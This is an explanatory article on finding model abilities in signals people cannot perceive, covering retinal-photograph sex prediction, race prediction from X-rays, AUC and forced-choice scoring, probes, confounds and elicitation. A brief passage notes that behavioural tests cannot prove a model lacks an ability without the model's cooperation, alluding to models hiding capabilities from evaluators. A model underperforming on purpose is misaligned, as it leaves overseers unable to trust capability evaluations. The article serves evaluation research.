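# Finding model capabilities in channels humans cannot perceive

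## What makes a signal imperceptible, and how a hidden ability is measured

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues found in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) that a neural network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had never learned to do. AI systems have also drawn correct conclusions from information that people miss in other pictures and in sound, word choice and strings of numbers. A channel is any medium that carries information to or from a model, and an imperceptible signal is information that people miss in a channel. Models can also produce such signals in the images, numbers and text they output.

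These abilities are hard to find because people usually write tests for abilities they can imagine and would recognise. An eye doctor writing a test for a machine that reads retinal images would list eye diseases, but would be unlikely to think of including the patient's sex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the omission of relevant abilities as one way evaluations fail. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, asks designers to define a capability before they test for it, then check that the test can distinguish it from behaviour that merely resembles it. That is good advice for testing reasoning or planning, but it doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to define.

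The person who marks the test is a second obstacle. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) builds a mathematical theory of evaluation on the principle that if two inputs look identical to an evaluator, any judgement based on how they look must be the same for both.

### Three ways to miss a signal

Some signals are imperceptible because the senses cannot resolve them. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour too slightly for a person to see, however closely they look. An ordinary webcam still records the change, and software can recover the heart rate by averaging the colour of the facial skin in each frame. Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris (2026) tested one such program in *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement*.

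Other signals are visible but go unnoticed. Sorting day-old chicks by sex was reputed to take long experience to learn. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) recount in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar identified a simple distinguishing feature, which novices could see but had not known to look for. Once it was explained to them, the novices soon performed as well as professionals with many years of experience.

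A system can also draw distinctions for which people have no matching concept. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which most players would press on with a rook capture on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other wing, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Human players can see every piece and know the rules, but they lack the idea that makes this quiet move the right one. These distinctions are not sharply separate from ones that people have merely failed to notice, because Schut and colleagues count new combinations of familiar ideas as well as wholly new ideas.

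A case can move from one of these classes to another. Four leading grandmasters studied positions built around AlphaZero's concepts and got better at finding its moves, so a few humans could now use ideas that had no human counterpart before. Eye doctors have since learned some of the differences between male and female retinas. The pulse in the webcam video becomes visible once someone plots the average skin colour as a curve. The class is also not always clear at the start. When the retinal network first succeeded, nobody knew whether it relied on something too fine for the eye to see or on something doctors had overlooked for decades.

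### Scoring an ability the scorer lacks

People can check answers that they could not have given themselves. For example, a grader who cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph can still compare the network's prediction with the sex recorded in the patient's file. That entry is a reference label, a right answer that somebody obtained without inspecting the input (here, the photograph). In Mahran's terms, the file supplies a distinction that the grader cannot perceive.

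Finotti and colleagues got their reference labels from an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body. Eighteen volunteers each made ten webcam videos while the electrodes recorded their heartbeats. The team discarded one recording as an outlier and compared the heart rates from the video and the electrocardiogram across the other 179. The correlation was 0.97. The video method was about 1.5 beats per minute too low on average, and 95% of the differences were expected to fall between 7.4 beats below the electrocardiogram and 4.4 above it. The result shows that the signal is there and that software can recover it. Because the volunteers were cooperative, kept their heads still and sat in decent daylight, it doesn't show how accurate the method is in less favourable settings.

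A score of this kind is only as reliable as its labels. The same group had earlier compared its program with a heart-rate app on a phone, but switched to the electrocardiogram because the app makes small errors of its own. Researchers can easily test for sex and age because hospitals record them, but there are no labels for a property that nobody has thought of. Chess suited Schut and colleagues partly because it is easier to establish what is true in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

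Agreement with the labels also doesn't show how the system arrived at its answers. If a clinic photographed most of its male patients with one camera and most of its female patients with another, a network could score well by telling the cameras apart. The camera is then a confound, a property that varies with the label in the data and could explain the predictions without the supposed signal. Ruling out confounds requires further work, such as testing on photographs from a different clinic.

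### AUC and forced choice

Networks that sort cases into two kinds usually give each case a score, and somebody picks a cutoff. Accuracy depends on that cutoff and on the mix of cases. If 90% of the patients are women, a program that always answers "woman" is right 90% of the time.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Which class is called positive is a convention. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie counts as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, its scores put the two in the right order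 97 times in 100.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positive cases above the cutoff (the hit rate) against the share of negative cases above it (the false-alarm rate) as the cutoff moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* contains a short derivation. With the cutoff set at one negative case's score, the hit rate is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than that negative case. Averaging the hit rate over all the negative cases gives the probability above, and this average is also the area under the curve.

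People do not attach a numerical score to every picture, so researchers test them with a two-alternative forced choice. The person sees one case of each kind and must say which is which. "I don't know" is not allowed, and pure guessing gives 50%. The same task defines a model's AUC, which *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) treats as the probability of a correct forced choice. Medical physicists use this equivalence to compare human readers with mathematical ones. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) estimates the readers' AUC from the average share of correct choices in a human study. The human and model results that Delavari and colleagues report can therefore be compared on one scale. Ophthalmologists chose the male retina in 51.6% of pairs before any teaching, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.516, while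 the team's own network, trained on only about 3,300 photographs, reached 0.728.

For the comparison to be valid, the person has to choose the picture that gives the stronger impression, without habitually favouring the left or the right, and both sets of cases should come from the same population. There should also be enough trials. Someone who guesses on 100 pairs will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so one person's score of 57% could easily be chance.

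A formula links the AUC to how far apart the two sets of scores lie. Suppose that the scores of the positive cases and those of the negative cases both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, and let d be the difference between the two means in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To see why, draw one positive and one negative score at random and subtract the second from the first. The difference has mean d. Variances of independent quantities add, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation √2. The model orders the pair correctly when the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is Φ(d/√2).

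When d = 1, the argument is 1/√2, or about 0.707, and Φ(0.707) is about 0.76. A gap of two standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.92, and a gap of three gives 0.98. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the inverse formula, in which d is √2 times the z-score of the AUC (the value at which Φ equals the AUC). If the underlying scores were normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.728 would correspond to a gap of about 0.86 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.97 to about 2.7.

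Real scores often break the equal-spread assumption. Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019) use the general formula for the AUC, Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*. Here μ is the gap between the means and σ is the spread of the positive scores, both in units of the negative scores' standard deviation. If the positive scores are spread twice as widely as the negative ones, a gap of 1 gives an AUC of only about 0.67. The pairwise meaning of the AUC holds for distributions of any shape.

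At the same d, forced-choice accuracy is higher than accuracy on single cases. At d = 1, with equal numbers of both kinds and the best possible cutoff, a model labeling one case at a time is right about 69% of the time, compared with 76% when it can compare two. Comparing a person's single-picture accuracy with a model's AUC therefore makes the person look worse than the evidence warrants.

### What a good score is evidence of

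Poplin and colleagues decided before training that their network would predict sex. They gave it photographs labeled with each person's sex, and an algorithm gradually adjusted the network's internal settings to reduce its errors. A high score from such a network shows that the photographs contain the information and that a network can learn to extract it. It is little evidence of whether a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that accepts images, could do the same when asked.

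A general-purpose model acquires the ability as a by-product of training on broad data, without anyone choosing it, and the ability may go unnoticed until someone tries it. This matters in practice because building a purpose-trained system requires labelled data and a reason to collect it, whereas an ability in a general-purpose model is available to everyone who uses the model. AlphaZero falls between the two because its developers trained it to win at chess but did not specify the concepts it formed along the way.

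Researchers also distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses. Before a network produces an answer, it turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. An investigator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the network encodes the property, but its answers may not depend on that property. For example, a network that grades skin lesions might carry a trace of which camera took the picture through several layers without the trace affecting the grade. To show that the network uses the information, the investigator needs a further test, such as altering the relevant part of the activity and checking whether the answer changes. Schut and colleagues note that establishing a causal link between a concept and a network's predictions is difficult and is still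 being researched.

Mahran makes a similar distinction about a model's behaviour. To do a task, a model must separate the inputs that call for different answers, but separating them does not guarantee the right answers. In the extreme case, a program that copies its input back word for word responds differently to every possible input but is competent only at copying. The theory also shows that if a probe finds a distinction, the network must encode it. If the probe finds nothing, the network may still encode a distinction that the probe discarded, because two different patterns of activity can produce the same reading.

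### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools, examples or further training. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, presents it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* as a guard against underestimating what models can do. The effect of elicitation can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. In that work, the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

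This fits a definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from the philosophical literature: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The framework separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A competent model may perform poorly because the prompt is unclear, because it lacks a tool it needs, or because the testers shrank an image until the signal was gone. Test conditions can make a large difference even without a language model. Finotti and colleagues' pulse program had an average error of 3.4 beats per minute on ten-second videos and 0.8 on 100-second videos, so a tester who used only the short ones would have greatly underestimated how accurate it could be.

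Further training may create an ability instead of revealing one. If a general-purpose model can tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph only after training on a million labelled examples, it probably did not have the ability before. If a handful of examples is enough, the ability was probably already there. There is no agreed number of examples that separates the two cases, and Mahran considers a model with retrained weights to be, strictly, a different agent. Prompts and tools raise a milder version of this question, because a study can evaluate either the model alone or the whole system including its tools, and the two may have different abilities.

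Many varied failed attempts to elicit an ability are stronger evidence that a model lacks it than a single failure, but they aren't proof. Mahran argues that no test of behaviour alone can prove a model lacks an ability without the model's cooperation. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only one testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited the ability. A report that a model cannot read some signal therefore needs to list the prompts, tools and training that the testers tried.

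## Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Google researchers discovered that a network could tell sex from the retina during a training exercise in which they expected it to fail. Lily Peng, one of the paper's authors, recounted this in the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast episode *Dr. Lily Peng* (2023). An intern was learning to train networks on retinal photographs, and the team picked labels for her to practise on. Some were positive controls, such as diabetic eye disease, which a working network should be able to predict. The team chose self-reported sex as a negative control because they thought no network could predict it. When the intern said that hers could, Peng replied "No, you can't", but the team checked the work and the result held up. The intern's network did fail to predict how happy patients had said they were. Nelson (2019), in *Machine Learning Accelerating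 Scientific Discovery*, a talk on Google's scientific projects, also recalled that the team had set the task as a beginner's exercise and thought it wouldn't work.

### What the network could predict

A retinal photograph shows the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The bright spot is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels fan out from there. The macula, which provides sharp central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre.

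Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on almost 1.8 million retinal photographs from 48,101 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, although the UK Biobank group was mostly white and free of diabetes and the EyePACS group mostly Hispanic and diabetic.

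The networks predicted other properties too, with very uneven success. These are the results for the UK Biobank volunteers:

| Property | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error, years | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error, mmHg | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| Body mass index | Average error | 3.3 | 3.6 |

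For the last three rows, the baseline is the error from guessing the group's average for everyone. The network estimated body mass index hardly better than this baseline, but it estimated age much better and predicted sex almost perfectly.

Eye doctors could make sense of some of this because they already knew, for instance, that high blood pressure affects the vessels in the retina. But they knew of no sign of a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, although they had been looking into living eyes since the mid-1800s. In an essay for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, an eye doctor recalls that every ophthalmologist asked whether healthy retinas look different in men and women said no. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call the prediction "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers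 looking at retinas.

### Doubts and replications

Some researchers suspected that the network had found something other than anatomy. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, complained that nobody had replicated the result and that Google had neither shared the network nor explained it in detail. Their colleagues' guesses about what the network had detected ranged from the geometry of the blood vessels to, less seriously, traces of mascara.

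Google's own work gave reason for suspicion. Nelson described a network that told men from women almost perfectly from MRI scans of the head. When the researchers cut the brain out of the images, the AUC was still 0.997, and with the brain alone it fell to about 0.80. The network could evidently tell sex from some other part of the head, perhaps the face or the jaw, so its accuracy on the full scans didn't show that male and female brains look completely different.

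Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it identified the patient's sex correctly in 82.9% of the test images. This makes it unlikely that Google's result came from a simple mistake. It is weaker evidence against a confound, because Google had used many of the same photographs.

Korot and colleagues, clinicians who wrote no code, used a commercial Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. With 173,819 photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank volunteers, they got an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. UK Biobank used one camera model throughout, so the network could not have succeeded by telling camera models apart. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera model and saw older patients with more eye disease.

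Almost all of that drop came from diseased eyes. The network identified sex correctly in 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields photographs without disease at the fovea, about one point below its UK Biobank score, but in only 69.4% of the 108 with such disease. A network that relied on some quirk of UK Biobank's procedures should have done badly on the healthy eyes too. But both sets of records were British and anonymous, so the team couldn't rule out that a few people appeared in both.

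Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of only 0.80 using 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population. The signal therefore appears in separate collections of photographs, but none of these replications matched Google's 0.97. Google had about ten times as many training images as Korot's team, which probably explains part of the difference. The number of images can't be the only factor, because Munk's team scored lower than Korot's with a collection nearly as large, and disease in the patients' eyes may also have contributed.

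### Where the network looks

Poplin and colleagues tried to find the cue with attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each property without knowing which property the network was predicting. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%, but the doctors also ticked "nonspecific features" for half of the maps.

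Peng (2018) overstated what these maps show by writing, in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Google's announcement of the published paper, that they had opened the "black box". The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team had trained separately, and these may not have relied on the same cues as the main network. A map also shows only a cue's location. If it highlights the optic disc, the cue could be the disc's size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or the angle at which vessels leave it.

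Later results were consistent for the disc but less so for the macula. Dieck and colleagues covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues used a type of network that scores small patches separately and adds up the evidence. They found that the disc gave the most evidence that an eye was male and the macula gave the most evidence that it was female.

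Korot and colleagues suggested that the fovea matters, because the network did poorly on eyes with foveal disease. That is plausible, but the network was trained on UK Biobank volunteers, who are generally healthy, so it had seen few badly diseased eyes and might have done poorly on them wherever the cue was. The network was still right 77% of the time on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, so at least part of the signal survives in such images.

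Google's researchers tried two other approaches, according to Nelson. They cut the photographs into blocks of 64 by 64 pixels and shuffled the blocks, and a network could still predict sex fairly well, which suggests that much of the information is local. They also used an image generator to turn typically female retinas into typically male ones and back, but ophthalmologists who looked at the results could not tell what was changing.

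### Features measured by hand

A group at Kagoshima University in Japan started with features that eye doctors could already measure. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. On average, women have a more oval optic disc, vessels that run closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. A statistical formula that combined such measurements to predict sex scored 63.2% in children with an average age of 8.5, 77.9% in people in their twenties and 80.4% in people over 40. Because the differences grow around puberty, the group suspects that sex hormones play a part.

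These figures are probably AUCs, although the group calls them accuracies. The group writes in its methods section that it measured accuracy by the area under the curve, and both Dieck's and Korot's teams quote the 77.9% as an AUC. The group's latest data fit this reading. The formula gives each eye a score from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and among 1,653 healthy eyes men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each sex. This gap of about 1.26 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81. The hand-measured features therefore carry a good deal of information about sex, though much less than the best network extracts.

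Delavari and colleagues raise two objections to the original study of young adults. The study tested about 40 features on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences it found could be due to chance. It also chose the features from clinical knowledge, so nobody knows whether a network uses them.

Dieck and colleagues found one of the same features by starting from their network. Their maps led them to examine the vessels around the disc, where they found that the angles between certain vessels differ between the sexes. They also ruled out a possible genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people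 with the syndrome as female, so it evidently didn't rely on the pattern.

### Fourteen hypotheses, then nine, then five

Delavari and colleagues used a network only to generate ideas, then tested each idea on photographs the network had never seen. They excluded eyes with any disease, in case some diseases are more common in one sex. The network's AUC was 0.728 on photographs from Vancouver but only 0.658 on a public collection from many hospitals. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

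The team then examined attention maps, which mainly highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. They also had the network alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. In the "male" versions, thick tubes resembling blood vessels appeared and the disc stood out more sharply. The researchers concluded that the vessels and disc might both be more prominent in men, and turned this idea into 14 measurable predictions, including that the area around the disc is darker in men and that men's vessels have more branches.

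Nine of the 14 predictions held in the first test, on 100 new photographs. The team retested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five held again. Men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The ring around the disc was also darker in men.

The second test mattered because the effects shrank. The difference in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the first test to 0.27 in the second. The difference in disc size fell from 0.71, one of the larger effects, to 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The first test used only 100 photographs, so a difference had to reach roughly a third of a standard deviation to be significant. All five verified differences were smaller than that in the second test, between 0.19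 and 0.30, so they passed the first test only because chance had exaggerated them. Other real differences of the same size could easily have failed the first test. Two of the five passed the second test narrowly, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048.

### Teaching people the cue

Delavari and colleagues next tested whether people could learn these differences. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs each judged 100 pairs, choosing the male eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes with a short illustrated presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs, seeing the right answer after each pair. After training, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

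The ophthalmologists' scores rose from 51.6% to 65.9% after training, and the novices' rose from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of reading retinal images gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Scores after training varied no more than chance alone would produce, so there is little sign that some people learned the task much better than others. Both groups had done better during the practice pairs (74% for the ophthalmologists and 80% for the novices), and the study doesn't establish why their scores then dropped.

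After training, the readers matched the team's own network on the public photographs but scored below it on those from Vancouver. Delavari and colleagues say this is consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network, but matching scores could also come from different cues. Everyone in the study had both the presentation and the practice. Without a group that only practised, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the features and how much from seeing 50 labelled pairs.

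*From AI to Eye*, a small study of knee X-rays by Faghani, Tiegs-Heiden and colleagues, included a comparison of this kind. They trained a network that told men's knees from women's with 96% accuracy. Six readers, who began at 62%, then studied X-rays labelled by sex. Three of them also saw maps of the regions that influenced the network's predictions. Two weeks later, the six averaged 77% on 50 new X-rays.

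The three readers with maps reached 80% and the three without reached 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Only the group with maps improved significantly from its starting point, but with so few readers that is weak evidence that the maps helped. Faghani and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the improvement to the maps, and suggest that knowing the task was possible motivated the readers. Knees are also a milder case than retinas, because the readers were already somewhat better than chance at the start.

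Practice with labelled examples doesn't always help much. Dieck and colleagues ran an online quiz with a tutorial on vessel angles and 50 practice photographs with feedback. After this training, the roughly 200 people who finished the quiz averaged only 54% correct, and the best scored about 70%. They judged single photographs, but under the usual assumptions their average would still be only about 56% on pairs. The features taught in Delavari's study may therefore partly explain its better result, though its participants and photographs were also different.

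### Between 66% and 0.97

The formula that links AUC to the gap between two groups shows how little any one of the verified features can do. The largest, the number of branching points, differs between men and women by 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who counted them perfectly and always chose the eye with more would be right in

Φ(0.30/√2) ≈ 0.58,

or 58% of pairs. With the weakest of the five features, the figure is 55%.

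Several weak cues add up to a stronger one. If they are independent and normally distributed with equal spread in both sexes, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its own gap. The combined gap is then the square root of the sum of the squared gaps:

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

For the five verified features this gives 0.55, or 65% of pairs, which is very close to the trained readers' score. But three of the five describe the same tree of vessels and surely overlap. Counting those three as one feature gives about 62%. The readers did slightly better than that, so they may have learned something beyond these features from the practice pairs.

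An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between the sexes, which would take nearly 80 independent cues of 0.30 standard deviations each. This fits Peng's explanation on NEJM AI Grand Rounds that the network seems to combine many small effects, each of which shifts the probability slightly, whereas people are good at spotting large ones. A few strong cues that nobody has yet described would also produce the same score.

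Ipek Oruc, who led the Vancouver work, takes the gap between 66% and 100% to mean that more differences remain to be found, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health. A fairer target is 0.97, the score of a network trained on nearly two million photographs, since nobody has shown that the photographs contain enough information for a perfect score. The hypotheses the readers learned came from a weaker network, which was trained on a few thousand photographs and reached only 0.73 at best, so most of the gap is between the two networks.

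Recent work has only slightly narrowed down which retinal features reveal a patient's sex. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,071 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, after matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The better network had an AUC of 0.75. Its attention maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The maps for healthy eyes had looked much the same for both sexes. The team says that the specific features behind this are still unclear. Yamashita and colleagues also acknowledge that their 42 measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes.

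In Munk and colleagues' clinical population, networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina, compared with 0.80 from photographs. Men's and women's retinas may therefore differ in the thickness or structure of their layers, which a flat photograph would show only indirectly.

Doctors could not perceive sex in the retina partly because nobody had known where to look. The darker ring and the denser vessels are visible, and a novice can learn to use them in 15 minutes. We still don't know whether people have also overlooked the rest of the signal, or whether it consists of brightness differences too fine for the eye or of more weak cues than anyone could weigh at once. A direct test would be to repeat Delavari's procedure with a network that reaches 0.97 and see how far above 66% people can get.

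## Predicting recorded race from X-rays

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard neural networks can predict race very accurately from an X-ray. This is more surprising than finding some trace of sex in the retina, since sex affects the body in many known ways. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, and point out that people vary more genetically within races than between them.

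The reference labels were the patients' self-reported races. Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford; and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Together they held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The networks classified these patients as Asian, Black or White. The team left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded differently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans. For other kinds of image, the networks only had to tell Black patients from White patients.

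The chest X-ray networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. A network for chest CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a three-dimensional picture, had an AUC of 0.96 on its own collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. The AUC was about 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues say that radiologists tacitly believe this task is almost impossible for people. The radiologists are probably right, but the article reports no forced-choice test of them like the one ophthalmologists took with retinal images. The evidence that people can't see the signal is therefore weaker here than in the retinal studies.

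### The explanations Gichoya's team tested

The team suspected several confounds, and checked them in two ways. One was to give a simple classifier only the suspected confound and see how well it predicted race. These were the results, with the image networks for comparison:

| What the classifier received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
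| Disease labels | 0.61 at best |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at best |
| A mammogram | 0.81 |
| A chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The other check was whether the network could still predict race when the confound was held constant or removed from the images. Among patients of similar body mass, the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. On X-rays where the radiologist had found nothing wrong, it was 0.95 for Black patients, slightly higher than on the whole collection. Age and sex made no appreciable difference either.

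Bone density was a plausible explanation because Black patients have denser bones on average, and denser bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, and the networks still had AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.95. They could not check whether some bone remained visible.

One result fits less well. A network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with the same mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75. The article lists this figure but doesn't discuss it in the main text. Balancing the diseases may have left too few images to learn from, but we would also expect a drop if differences in disease had been helping the network.

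The recorded confounds fall far short of explaining the network's accuracy. By the formula that links AUC to the gap between two groups, their AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, and the network's AUC of 0.98 to about 2.9. A network that added up independent cues would need about 28 of them to reach 0.98, each as informative as age, sex, disease and body build combined. This comparison somewhat understates what those properties could contribute, because a hospital record reduces them to a few numbers. For example, it may summarize body build as a body mass index, whereas an X-ray shows the width of the shoulders and where the fat lies.

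The team next looked for a single part of the image that accounted for the predictions, but didn't find one. They divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square hardly affected the predictions, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The area outside the lungs was more informative than the lungs, but neither matched the full image.

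Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The networks did well on low-pass images until the blurring was very severe, and on high-pass images even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 4 by 4 pixels greatly lowered the AUC but left it above chance. The coarse structure and the fine texture evidently each carry enough information for a good prediction. The team concluded that developers probably could not make a model "colourblind" by removing race from the images.

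### How the images were taken

Medical images carry traces of where, how and why they were taken, and a network that relies on these traces instead of signs of the disease has learned a shortcut. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, cite networks that recognised collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned which hospital an X-ray came from.

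A network could predict race in the same way if hospitals took images of different groups under different conditions. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely. Their networks could predict race from images taken on a single type of machine and from images taken at a single site, and all the patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

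Lotter (2024) found reason to doubt that presumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter's work showed that technical parameters, especially the view, contribute substantially to race prediction. A patient who can stand usually has the X-ray taken from back to front. A patient in bed has it taken from front to back, often with a portable machine, and this view makes the heart look larger. If patients of one race arrive through the emergency department more often, the view becomes a clue to race even though every patient in the hospital goes through "the same process".

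Sutariya and Petersen call these parameters major contributors but don't quantify their contribution. Other work suggests that a network can predict race without many of them. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used images from one model of X-ray machine and held the tube voltage and exposure constant. Networks that received the full images still had AUCs of about 0.99. This rules out the machine's model and settings as the main explanation. It doesn't contradict Lotter, because the controls did not explicitly include the view.

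Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much a network can learn from brightness alone. They counted the pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray and discarded their positions, so the shapes of the ribs, heart and lungs were lost. A classifier given only these counts distinguished Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77.

That figure comes from 298,827 images pooled from several institutions, and the pooling probably inflated it. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images were of Black patients, compared with 40% of the others. Predicting race only from whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore give an AUC of about 0.63. The type of classifier behind the pooled figure scored 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other images together. But a neural network reached 0.75 on images from Emory alone, all taken with one model of machine at a fixed tube voltage, so pooling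 doesn't explain the whole result.

Even an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a gap of only about 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for an AUC of 0.99. Overall brightness therefore provides at most about a third of the separation possible with the full image. Brightness also depends on body size as well as imaging technique, because larger bodies absorb more X-rays.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple preprocessing removes the signal. They trained networks to detect disease, then used a probe to predict race from the networks' internal activity. The probe's AUCs were much lower than Gichoya's because the networks had never been trained to predict race. Without preprocessing, the AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, a dataset the networks had not trained on.

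On MIMIC-CXR, none of the three methods made much difference. On CheXpert, cropping the image to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59, about a quarter of its margin above chance, and barely affected disease detection. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it further, to 0.57, but made the network noticeably worse at detecting disease. Evening out the contrast had no effect. We can't tell how much these methods would lower the AUC of a network trained to predict race.

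These shares overlap, so they can't be added up. Brightness depends partly on the view and the exposure, and cropping removes some of the same body fat that affects the pixel counts. Nobody has yet assembled a set of known cues that together reach 0.98.

### Vital signs and health insurance

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen instead of images, and traced much of the signal to a measuring device. They used data from 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients in American hospitals, matched for age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74.

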